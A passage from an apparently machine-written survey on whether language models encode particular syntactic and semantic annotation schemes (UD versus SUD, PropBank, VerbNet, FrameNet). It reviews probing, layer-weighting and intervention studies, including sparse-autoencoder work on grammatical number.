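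The method could test whether UD's lead over SUD in probing experiments extends to the structure the two schemes share. It can't show which scheme a model follows, because the shared tree leaves out the structure where they differ.

### Clusters that cut across UD's labels

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) combined supervised and unsupervised analysis. They trained structural probes on UD trees in 11 languages. The probes' average UUAS was 76.8, 22 points above the better baseline for each language. Probes trained on ten of the languages still averaged 70.4 on the eleventh. The probes were trained to predict distances between words, so they never received labels such as "subject" or "object".

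For every gold link, Chi and colleagues then subtracted the dependent's transformed vector from its head's, and plotted the results with t-SNE, a technique that places similar vectors close together. Links with the same UD label mostly formed clusters, even across languages, but there were exceptions:

| UD's labels | Clusters in the plot |
|---|---|
| One label for adjectives that modify nouns | Separate clusters for adjectives before and after the noun |
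| One label for determiners | Separate clusters for definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives |
| Negative words such as "not" share a label with other adverbs | A separate cluster for negative words |
| Different labels for direct and indirect objects | One cluster |
| Different labels for "who" in "the man who is hungry" and "that" in "I know that she saw me" | One cluster |

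The negation cluster shows how much the comparison depends on the scheme. The first version of UD had a separate label for negation, which the second version dropped, so the cluster agrees with the first version but not the second.

The clusters are unlikely to come only from individual words, since articles from English, French and German appear together. In a network with random weights, the clusters mostly corresponded to single words, such as "for". The main groups also remained when Chi and colleagues replaced the probe's transformation with one that did not use a treebank. But they judged the clusters by eye, and a simpler plotting technique showed no clear pattern. They also do not claim that BERT uses these distinctions in its predictions.

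Gold trees still determined which pairs of words were in the plot. For the running sentence, the plot would include the link between "slept" and "garden" but not the one between "slept" and "in". The clusters can therefore suggest that a UD label is too broad or too narrow, but not that UD links the wrong words.

### Asking people and models to delete words

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, looked for phrases in behaviour instead of hidden states. Participants read that John has a special way of speaking and would say "she had" for "She had an idea". They then guessed what he would say for "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" deletes "some orders", which is a constituent, while "We put some" deletes "orders together", which is not a constituent.

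Both people and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) deleted constituents more often than chance in English and Chinese. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results. ChatGPT was less consistent across languages than people. On sentences with the same structure in both languages, it deleted a constituent 87% of the time in English but only 43% in Chinese, while native Chinese speakers did so 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese.

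Liu and colleagues then reconstructed whole trees by pairing each test sentence with many different examples. Suppose that over 1,000 trials with "John found the cat", participants delete "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] has the first two strings as constituents and so explains 97% of the deletions, while [[John found] [the cat]] explains 56%. In the actual experiment, the best trees explained about 80% of deletions for both people and ChatGPT, and they resembled treebank trees more than expected by chance.

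Whether a phrase's meaning was plausible had little effect on what native speakers or ChatGPT deleted, and ChatGPT still favoured constituents in grammatical nonsense sentences. According to the supplement to the published article, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), people's results did not change significantly over the 24 trials, so they probably did not learn the preference for constituents during the experiment.

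The experiment is reasonable evidence that people and models treat some strings of words as units, but a treebank still shaped it. Every example deleted a treebank constituent, so participants may have copied the kind of string they had seen deleted. A useful control would delete a string such as "had an" from "She had an idea" and check whether participants still deleted constituents from the next sentence. Liu and colleagues' baseline, a small neural network, failed to learn the task from one example. But it had no previous training on sentences, so its failure doesn't rule out a simpler strategy in ChatGPT, such as deleting everything from a determiner to the next noun. The reconstruction algorithm also returns a binary tree whatever the participants delete.

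Most deletions also don't distinguish constituency trees from dependency trees. In the running sentence, frequent deletions of "the garden" or "slept in the garden" would count against UD, but not against SUD or the Penn-style tree. Only deletions of "has slept in the garden" would favour the Penn-style tree over both UD and SUD.

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the revised article in September 2025, with 372 participants instead of the preprint's 338, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*. Referees had raised "quite substantial concerns" about the submitted version, according to the *Peer Review File* (2025). That version's title included the phrase "constituency representation". The published title uses "tree-structured sentence representation" instead, which fits the evidence better because dependency trees also divide sentences into nested units.

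## Does the choice of scheme also matter for semantic roles?

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. John is the giver in both "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John", although he is the subject of only the first sentence. Linguists disagree about how many roles there are and how to define them. In the one direct comparison of role schemes, the choice of scheme changed which layers of multilingual BERT a probe used for the verb, but had little effect on which layers it used for the participants.

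### One sentence under four schemes

These are the labels for "Mary bought a book from John". The proto-role ratings are illustrative:

| Participant | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet | Semantic proto-roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Arg0 | Agent | Buyer | acted on purpose: 5; changed possession: 1 |
| a book | Arg1 | Theme | Goods | acted on purpose: 1; changed possession: 5 |
| from John | Arg2 | Source | Seller | acted on purpose: 4; changed possession: 1 |

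PropBank numbers each verb's participants. Arg0 is usually the most agent-like and Arg1 the most affected, but the meaning of the higher numbers depends on the verb. VerbNet has about 30 roles with general definitions and groups verbs by the grammatical patterns they allow. FrameNet groups verbs by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and each frame has its own roles. In the proto-role scheme, annotators rate each participant on 11 properties instead of giving it a named role.

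In "Mary bought a book from John", Mary is Arg0 in PropBank and Agent in VerbNet. In "John sold Mary a book", she becomes Arg2 and Recipient, but FrameNet labels her the Buyer in both sentences. PropBank is the closest of these schemes to syntax, so its labels are the easiest to predict from grammar.

### Which layers a role probe uses

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, used 11,300 English and 2,800 German sentences in which every participant had a PropBank, a VerbNet and a FrameNet label. They froze multilingual BERT and trained a single linear layer as a probe to predict each participant's role from its vector and the verb's.

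Instead of probing one layer at a time, they gave the probe a weighted average of all the layers:

```
mixed vector  =  γ × (s_0·h_0 + s_1·h_1 + … + s_12·h_12)

s_l  =  exp(a_l) / (exp(a_0) + exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_12))
```

Here h_l is the word's hidden state at layer l, and layer 0 is the input to the first layer. Training fits the numbers a_l and the overall scale γ along with the probe's parameters. The second line makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. With three layers and values of 0, 0 and 1 for a_l, the weights would be 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. Researchers usually take a large weight as a sign that the layer is informative for the task. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained separate weights for the verb and the participant, so they could examine each word on its own.

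A common summary of the weights is their centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by s_l. But this hides the shape of the distribution. A probe that divides its weight equally between layers 1 and 11 has the same centre as one that uses only layer 6. Kuznetsov and Gurevych therefore also compared the full set of weights with those of simpler "anchor" tasks, such as identifying the word, its dictionary form, its part of speech or its dependency relation. Because the weights add up to 1, they could treat them as probabilities and use a standard measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

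```
D(p, q)  =  sum over layers of  p_l × log(p_l / q_l)
```

It is zero when two probes weight the layers identically. The table shows which anchor tasks the role probes resembled:

| Word and scheme | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, PropBank | Dependency relations | Word identity |
| Verb, VerbNet | Word identity, but deeper than FrameNet | Word identity |
| Verb, FrameNet | Word identity | Word identity |
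| Participant, all three schemes | Dependency relations and part of speech | Dependency relations and part of speech |

Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the German PropBank result to how its labels were produced. The English labels are original PropBank annotation, which numbers roles without regard to frames. The German labels come from a FrameNet-labeled corpus that other researchers converted semi-automatically to PropBank style. The conversion kept the numbering consistent within each frame, so the German labels still contain some of FrameNet's grouping of verbs. If this explanation is right, two treebanks can give different probing results even when their labeling schemes have the same name.

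### Does the difference come from the model or the labels?

The hidden states were the same for all three schemes, so the differences must come from the information needed to predict each scheme's labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that the lower layers implicitly encode verb senses, since VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on them. But recognising the verb may be enough, even without its sense. "Buyer" is possible with "buy" and "sell" but not with "sleep", so a probe that identifies the verb can rule out most FrameNet roles without any information about the participant. In English PropBank, the same few labels are available for most verbs, so grammatical information about whether the verb is active or passive helps more.

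The label sets also differ greatly in size:

| Scheme | English roles | English accuracy | German roles | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

The number of labels alone probably doesn't explain the result. German PropBank has fewer than half as many roles as English VerbNet, yet its verb probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. A better test would divide the English verbs into arbitrary groups and give each group its own version of the five PropBank labels. If the probe then shifted to the lower layers, grouping the verbs would be enough to produce the result, even when the groups made no semantic sense.

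The difference in the amount of data is harder to rule out as an explanation. The German corpus has 5,500 labelled participants and the English one has 23,900. German FrameNet has about 18 examples per role on average, compared with nearly 4,800 for English PropBank. Kuznetsov and Gurevych point out that the German probes still found layers similar to those found by the English probes, despite their low accuracy. That is reassuring for VerbNet and FrameNet, but the German and English results differ for PropBank. Training the English PropBank probe on only 5,500 participants would show whether the smaller corpus could explain this difference.

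Even the "layers used for syntax" were identified using a particular annotation scheme. The English dependency anchor used the labels and heads from a 2009 parsing competition, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych did not test whether Universal Dependencies (UD) would give the same layers.

The layer weights have their own problems as measurements. Information that first appears in layer 3 may still be available in layer 9, so a large weight on layer 9 shows only that the information was easy for the probe to use there. The weights also depend on the length of the vectors. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, it needs ten times the weight to contribute equally. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that this makes the weights misleading for XLNet, whose input vectors are extremely short. Vector lengths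 are fairly even across layers in the English BERT they tested, so the problem is probably smaller for BERT models, though they warn that even minor differences might matter.

The results for proto-roles are similar to those for named roles, but the evidence is weaker. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate probe for each of the 11 properties on another English dataset. The verb weights were not clearly concentrated in any layers. The participant weights followed the same pattern as dependency relations for some properties, mostly ones typical of subjects, such as acting on purpose. The mean squared error ranged from 0.47 for being sentient to 1.29 for existing as a physical object. It is hard to say which properties the probes predict well without knowing the error from always guessing the average rating.

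### Do models process language in a fixed order?

Researchers often cite layer weights as evidence that a model processes language in stages. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT handles parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in roughly the same order.

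The position of semantic roles in that order came from PropBank. With VerbNet or FrameNet, the part of the probe that reads the verb uses lower layers than the dependency probe does, while the part that reads the participant uses about the same layers. "Semantic roles" therefore have no single position across schemes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych keep the idea of a pipeline by suggesting that the model identifies the verb's sense first and the participants' roles later. Older role-labelling programs worked this way, but Kuznetsov and Gurevych reached their interpretation after seeing the weights.

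Later tests raised more basic doubts. Besides the layer weights, Tenney and colleagues used a second measure. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. The average layer number, weighted by these improvements, is the "expected layer":

```
expected layer  =  sum of (l × gain from layer l)  /  sum of all gains
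```

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, calculated how well each measure matched the proposed order. The correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer but a non-significant 0.32 for the centre of gravity of the layer weights. They also objected to using the expected layer as a measure. For every task, the largest gain came in the first four of BERT-large's 24 layers. The more semantic tasks had smaller gains spread more evenly over the remaining layers, and this alone raises their expected layer. If every layer contributed equally, the expected layer would be 12.5, even though the task would have no particular location. Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a pipeline no better than it fits syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

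In Niu and colleagues' experiments on BERT-base, the layer with the largest weight varied between sentences and between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Kuznetsov and Gurevych do not report how much their weights vary between runs, so small differences between their schemes may not be reliable. The division of tasks into "syntactic" and "semantic" is also open to dispute. Niu and colleagues used a test set that classifies tense and whether the subject is singular or plural as semantic, but they agree with a reviewer that both are arguably syntactic.

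The layer at which a model appears to handle a task also depends on the distance between the words in the probing examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, found that BERT's expected layer was lower for dependencies than for named entities (such as people and places) whenever both sets of examples covered the same range of distances. The order reversed when the dependency examples all spanned nine or more words and the entity examples three to five. By changing the mix of distances in the data for seven tasks, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders.

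UD and SUD link words at different distances, which is another way the choice of scheme can affect the supposed order of stages. Distance doesn't explain the results for semantic roles, though, because Kuznetsov and Gurevych used the same pairs of words for all three schemes.

Some version of the order does recur in other models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, but with information spread over more layers than one would infer from the best-scoring layer alone. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax followed by semantics as the "emergent consensus" for large language models, and partially confirms it. These findings are compatible with the criticisms if the order is only a loose tendency.

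No one appears to have repeated the comparison of role schemes on models from 2025 or 2026. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tried to avoid the choice by replacing role labels with questions such as "Who took a walk?" They trained small causal models from scratch and tested whether a probe could find the answer in the sentence. For the largest model, with 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, the probe reached an F1 of 44.7 with the pretrained layers frozen. The F1 was 26.1 with random layers and 65.8 with the whole model trainable. Griffiths and Musolesi didn't need role names for the probing test, but they used them again when they looked for "Agent neurons" and "Location neurons".

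### A useful analysis may be one the model lacks

In *Linguistic Frameworks Go Toe-to-Toe at Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling*, Prange, Schneider and Kong (2022) asked which linguistic analysis helps a model most when researchers supply it directly. They gave GPT-2 gold graphs for English newspaper sentences. For each upcoming word, they fed a small network the nearby part of the graph, with later words hidden, and added the network's scores for the possible next words to GPT-2's own.

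They measured the result as perplexity, where a value of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely options. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45.9 after training on the same text without graphs. Adding graphs lowered it:

| Graphs | Type | Labels | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD | Syntactic, dependency | 39 | 32.7 |
| DM | Semantic, dependency | 59 | 31.4 |
| PSD | Semantic, dependency | 90 | 30.7 |
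| Penn Treebank, phrase labels | Syntactic, constituency | 38 | 29.8 |
| Penn Treebank, with functions such as subject | Syntactic, constituency | 537 | 29.0 |
| PTG | Semantic, constituency | 72 | 26.8 |
| EDS | Semantic, constituency | 10 | 24.7 |

Prange and colleagues use "constituency" broadly, for any graph whose nodes don't each stand for exactly one word. The best graphs have only ten labels, so their advantage doesn't come from a large label set. The models also relied on the content of the graphs. Perplexity rose by 106 on average when models trained on correct graphs were given graphs whose nodes were attached to the wrong words.

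The formats DM and EDS come from the same underlying grammar, and PSD and PTG also share a source. In both pairs, the constituency version gave better predictions, which suggests that the type of representation matters even when much of the content is the same.

But the experiment puts dependency graphs at a disadvantage. In UD, the head of "has" in "She has slept in the garden" is "slept", which is hidden when the model predicts "has". Under Prange and colleagues' rules, the UD graph would supply earlier words for only two of the six predictions ("slept" and "garden"). SUD would supply them for four, because it also links "has" to "She" and "in" to "slept". SUD might therefore beat UD only because English function words tend to come before the content words they go with. A constituency graph can still supply a phrase node when the phrase's later words are hidden, and the node's label may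 reveal what kind of word comes next. As Prange and colleagues acknowledge, the annotators had seen the whole sentence, so the graphs contain information that GPT-2 could not have had when predicting the next word.

Low perplexity in this experiment also doesn't mean that GPT-2 represents the analysis. If GPT-2 already contained and fully used everything in the EDS graphs, adding them would not improve its predictions. The large gain suggests that the graphs supply something GPT-2 lacks or fails to use. UD's smaller gain could mean that GPT-2 already has much of the information in UD, or that this information is less helpful for predicting the next word.

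To separate these possibilities, researchers would also have to measure how much of each graph they can recover from GPT-2's hidden states. *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies* (2020) tested RoBERTa this way, comparing a probe on frozen hidden states with a system that could also adjust the model's weights. A small gap in performance between the two indicates that the model already contains most of the relevant information. Running the same comparison on GPT-2 with all seven kinds of graph would show whether the most useful graphs are the ones GPT-2 represents worst.

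## Is there a fact about which grammar a model uses, and can interventions find it?

Asking whether a model uses UD or SUD makes sense only if something about the model could make one answer right. Philosophers and linguists argued over the same question about human speakers long before language models. Researchers can intervene on a model far more freely than on a person, and by doing so they have learned a good deal about how models handle number agreement. But no intervention has yet shown whether a model uses UD or SUD, mainly because neither scheme by itself predicts anything about a model's computations.

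### Two grammars, the same sentences

For W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, a rule guides a person's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. He imagined that some Danish schools teach English from an old grammar modelled on Latin, and others from a modern one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences (the weak equivalence of Gaifman's theorem), and the pupils all end up speaking alike. Both grammars then fit every pupil's speech, but each guides only the pupils who learned it. Neither guides native speakers, who mostly learned no rules.

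Quine was questioning Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state them. If Chomsky is right, two grammars can allow the same sentences and one can still be wrong, because it gives the sentences the wrong trees. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help, because linguists don't yet know what they mean by the question.

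Quine allowed that a speaker's willingness to make certain transformations or inferences might provide a criterion for which grammar the speaker uses, but he thought linguists needed to say what that criterion was. Liu and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test when they asked people and models to delete words from sentences, since the deletions favour some divisions of a sentence over others.

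A model's ability to state a rule also doesn't show that the rule guides what it writes. Current models that can write both UD and SUD trees on request have some knowledge of both annotation manuals, but they may not use either when they write ordinary English.

Linguists can also draw trees for convenience, without believing that speakers have them. Quine pointed out that rules for building new sentences can be easier to write if they refer to the trees of earlier ones. UD could likewise be a convenient way to summarise what a model does even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

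### Can causes decide what behaviour cannot?

Chomsky replied in *Reflections on Language* (1975) that this is normal in any science, because a finite body of evidence always fits more than one theory. Linguists, like physicists, can look for more evidence, and they aren't limited to judgments about which sentences are acceptable. How children learn a language, how other languages work and how people perceive speech may all bear on which grammar is right.

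The philosopher Gareth Evans offered a more definite criterion in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. One theory lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives a meaning to each name and predicate and adds a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, but they have different implications for how a speaker understands the language. If the second theory describes how the speaker works, then someone who forgets one name should lose ten sentences at once, and someone who learns an eleventh name should gain ten.

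In 1987, Martin Davies developed this into a general requirement that the causal structure of the speaker mirror the structure of the theory. Where the theory uses one rule to derive many sentences, one state of the speaker should explain why the speaker understands all of them.

Although Evans and Davies were writing about theories of meaning, their criterion suits language models well because a researcher can switch off a component and see which abilities disappear together. However, UD and SUD are annotation schemes that specify the finished tree but not the steps for building it, so they provide no derivations for a model's causal structure to mirror.

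Nefdt and Baggio (2023), in *Notational variants and cognition*, apply similar reasoning to dependency and constituency grammars. Many linguists regard these as notational variants, but Nefdt and Baggio argue that they can still be meaningfully compared using evidence about cognition. They also raise the possibility that people can represent both kinds of structure, either in parallel or as alternatives. If models can too, evidence that a model uses phrases would not be evidence against it using dependencies.

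### What the trees predict about "The keys have fallen"

The two dependency schemes analyse this sentence as follows:

```
UD                      SUD
fallen  (root)          have  (root)
├── keys                ├── keys
│   └── The             │   └── The
└── have                └── fallen
```

English speakers say "have" rather than "has" because "keys" is plural. SUD links "keys" directly to "have", but that link describes the sentence, not where a network stores the information that "keys" is plural or how that information reaches the verb. The direct link therefore doesn't establish that SUD describes the mechanism of agreement better.

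To get a prediction from a tree, researchers need a linking hypothesis, which states what the tree implies about a model's vectors or computations. Linguists who study human readers use such hypotheses too. For example, in *Syntax*, Gibson (2025) explains many effects in reading behaviour and brain activity by assuming that words are harder to connect when they are farther apart. Under this assumption, UD and SUD lead to different predictions about reading, because the subject is two words from its head in UD and one word away in SUD.

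Here are two possible linking hypotheses for a language model:

| Linking hypothesis | Prediction with UD | Prediction with SUD |
|---|---|---|
| A linear transformation places linked words closest together | "keys" is closer to "fallen" than to "have" | "keys" is closer to "have" than to "fallen" |
| Attention heads pass number information along links | It goes from "keys" to "fallen", and from there to "have" | It goes from "keys" straight to "have" |

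The first is the assumption behind the structural probe. The second is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a model uses a tree, but it runs into trouble with causal models, which read from left to right:

| Words read so far | Next word to predict |
|---|---|
| The | keys |
| The keys | have (not "has") |
| The keys have | fallen |

The model has to predict "have" before it processes "fallen", so the UD route is impossible. The SUD route doesn't describe the prediction either, because "have" isn't in the input yet. The model predicts from the hidden state of "keys", so number information doesn't have to move between words.

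In a longer sentence it does have to move. In "The keys I bought yesterday have fallen", the model predicts "have" from the hidden state of "yesterday". Number information must therefore get from "keys" to "yesterday", two words that neither scheme links. (Both attach "yesterday" to "bought", and "bought" to "keys".)

A route can also match a link by accident. Information about the subject helps a model predict "fallen" after "The keys have", because "fallen" is a more likely verb for keys than, say, "slept". That information has to travel from "keys" to "have", where the model makes the prediction. The route matches SUD's link between "keys" and "have", but the model uses it to predict a verb that suits the subject, and UD records that relation in its link between "keys" and "fallen".

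BERT reads the whole sentence at once, so timing rules out neither route there. For the same reason, researchers can't assume that a mechanism found in BERT works the same way in a causal model.

### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If models relied on the trees that probes find, one might expect a model with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each.

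They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on English newspaper sentences that a parser had annotated with UD trees. One was the structural probe, another was a variant of it that first rotates the hidden states and then rescales them, and the third predicted each word's head. They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, regardless of context, using only pairs with the same part of speech. The table shows how well each probe's score on the BLiMP sentences predicted a model's overall BLiMP accuracy:

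| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control (word meaning) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees were 10 points more accurate scored only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. R² is the share of the variation between models that the probe accounts for, and adjusted R² allows for chance. None of these relationships is statistically significant, and the control does about as well as the best syntactic probes.

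Results for single phenomena were no clearer. On subject–verb agreement, models with better trees did slightly worse. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on reflexives such as "themselves", but the control predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about equally well. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into isolated successes.

They also tested whether the probe found the one link that mattered in each sentence, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of four difficult test sets, for most models, the probe found the link and the model chose the right sentence, or both failed, in only 40% to 60% of pairs. Two unrelated abilities would match about that often. For example, if the probe found 70% of the links and the model got 70% of the pairs right, the outcomes would match 58% of the time by chance.

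The annotation scheme limited which sentences this test could use. In a sentence with "have alarmed", UD links the subject to "alarmed", but the verb that must agree with it is "have". Agarwal and colleagues removed every pair in which UD had no link between the subject and the agreeing verb, which left only 236 of 1,000 pairs in one agreement set and 345 in the other. With SUD they could presumably have kept many more, including sentences like "The keys have fallen".

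The study is good evidence against using a probe's score as a substitute for a grammatical test, but weaker evidence about whether models use the information that probes find. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.57. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they aren't 32 independent cases.

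More fundamentally, comparing how models differ may not reveal what they share. All the models might depend on roughly the same syntactic information and still score differently on BLiMP for other reasons, such as familiarity with the benchmark's vocabulary. Agarwal and colleagues did no interventions, and say that their mostly negative results left no correlation to investigate for causes. But a cause shared by all the models need not produce a correlation across them.

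Probes and grammatical tests may also measure different things. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, observed that conflicting results had made syntax appear both present in language models and absent from them. Part of their explanation is that researchers confuse syntactic structure with the ways languages express it. "The dog chased the cat from the room" has much the same structure in Finnish as in English, but Finnish marks the roles of the dog, the cat and the room with case endings, while English uses word order and the preposition "from".

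Agreement is another device that English uses to express structure. A model that prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" has passed a test of that device, while a tree probe targets the structure itself. Kulmizev and Nivre also count function words among these devices. That fits UD, which Nivre helped to design, because UD puts function words at the edges of the tree. SUD's trees stay closer to the means of expression, so a researcher who accepts the distinction between structure and its expression would still have to decide which of the two a probe should target.

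### Three ways to intervene

Interventions directly test what a model uses by changing a hidden state partway through the computation and letting the model finish. Researchers choose the change in three main ways.

**They can remove information.** Suppose a probe distinguishes singular from plural nouns by their position along one direction, w, a vector of length 1. The researcher subtracts that part of the hidden state h:

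```
new h  =  h − (w · h) w
```

Suppose a linear probe finds grammatical number along a direction w, where plural nouns have a value of 3 and singular nouns have −3. The researcher removes that direction, so all the nouns have a value of 0 along it. A new probe may still find number along another direction, so the researcher repeats the step until no linear probe works. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions, because any large change can damage a model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Amnesic Probing* (2021).

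Researchers can use a probe to edit a model's hidden states. For example, "She saw the man with the telescope" has two readings. The researcher makes small changes to the hidden states that bring the probe's tree closer to the tree for the other reading, and stops when the probe returns that tree. If the model's predictions then suit the other reading, the model probably uses some of the same information as the probe. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) found predictable effects of this kind, but they were not robust across models or probes.

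This method can't easily decide between UD and SUD, because converting a UD tree to SUD doesn't change the sentence's meaning, so there is no particular change in output to look for. When "telescope" is attached to "man" instead of "saw", the meaning does change, and it is clear which predictions should change with it. Researchers could instead use a UD-trained probe to edit a sentence's hidden states from one reading to the other, do the same with a SUD-trained probe, and compare how much each edit affects the output for a given amount of change to the hidden states.

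Researchers can copy part of a hidden state from one sentence into another. For example, they can run the model on "The key that the man lost" and "The keys that the man lost", copy part of the hidden state of "keys" into the same place in the "key" sentence, and check whether the model now prefers "are" to "is". Because the copied values come from a real sentence, they are less likely than an artificial edit to put the model in a state it would never normally be in.

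With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can make all of these changes to single features. The autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum:

```
hidden state  =  b + f_1·v_1 + f_2·v_2 + … + error
```

The vector b is constant, each v is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature. At any word, most features have a strength of zero. Removing a feature means setting its strength to zero, editing means choosing some other strength, and swapping means taking the strength from the paired sentence.

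### Shared features for number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used such features to ask whether a model has one representation of "plural" or a separate one for each language. They studied Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, both from 2024. They took labels such as number, gender and tense from UD treebanks in 23 languages, and trained a probe for each label and language on the model's middle layer. They then estimated which 32 features influenced each probe most.

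Up to half of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

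These figures measure the probes' accuracy rather than the model's grammar. They show that the probes depend on shared features, but the model might not use those features when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the model's output.

They tested output separately by having the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed a single feature at an artificial strength. This often changed the intended grammatical category, for example from present to past tense, and rarely disturbed others. But for some categories, one feature was not enough. The strengths also usually had to be higher than any that occur naturally, and some of the resulting text was nonsense. So the features can control grammar, but the experiment is weaker evidence of what they do at ordinary strengths.

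### How a small model marks the plural

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, followed a single phenomenon through one small model, Pythia-70M from 2023. They paired sentence openings that have a singular or a plural subject but are otherwise identical, such as "The man that the dog bites" and its counterpart with "men", and swapped the strengths of individual features between the two. For each of 367 verbs, they measured the effect on the model's choice of form:

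```
preference for singular  =  ln( P(singular form) / P(plural form) )
```

A positive value means the model gives the singular verb a higher probability than the plural. Unlikely verbs received less weight because the model's predictions for them are unreliable. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for example, it gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005, a preference of 0.34 for the singular.

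One feature in the first layer appears to mark nouns as plural. Replacing its value on a plural noun with its value on the paired singular noun pushed the model towards singular verbs, and the opposite swap pushed it towards plural ones. But the first swap worked better than the second, and features that mark singular nouns had less effect than those that mark plural nouns.

This result bears on a dispute in grammar. One analysis marks every noun as singular or plural, while another, called privative, marks only plural nouns and counts an unmarked noun as singular. The two analyses can allow exactly the same sentences, and Quine doubted that there was anything to discover in such cases. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia-70M uses the privative system, and they report similar results for two 2024 models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

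The conclusion depends on the linking hypothesis that a grammatical mark corresponds to a feature of the autoencoder, which may not hold here. Singular nouns are more common than plural ones, so the constant b in the autoencoder's sum might already lie closer to the singular. The autoencoder would then need a strong feature only for plurals, even if the model treated the two symmetrically. Repeating the swaps on whole hidden states, without an autoencoder, would help rule this out.

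Another feature shows how an intervention can mislead. When the researchers set it to a high value on the last word before the verb, the model strongly preferred plural verbs. But when nobody intervenes, the feature's strength in sentences like "The men that the dog bites" depends on whether "dog" is singular or plural, rather than "men", so the model doesn't use it to make the next verb agree with "men". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also require a feature to have clearly different strengths in singular and plural sentences without intervention.

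Which features researchers find also depends on how they search. A common shortcut estimates the effect of a large change from the effect of a tiny one. It found three plural features on the subjects of simple sentences but only one of them on nouns inside a relative clause, although full-sized changes showed that the other two had an effect there too. Brinkmann and colleagues chose their features with a more accurate version of this shortcut, but may still have missed some.

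The finding most relevant to UD and SUD is that the model uses one feature for plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. Such a model would process "The keys have fallen" and "The keys to the cabinet have fallen" partly through different mechanisms. Yet UD gives "keys" the same head and label in both sentences, and so does SUD. A single grammatical relation can therefore involve more than one mechanism, which is evidence against reading either tree as a literal map of the computation.

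These experiments all concern number, gender or tense, which UD and SUD label the same way. No published intervention appears to have tested whether any model uses UD's links rather than SUD's.

### What different kinds of evidence support

In Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the main complaint is that researchers often draw causal conclusions from evidence that doesn't support them. Applied to agreement, their distinctions look like this:

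| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can tell from the hidden state that "keys" is plural | The information is available there | Whether the model uses it |
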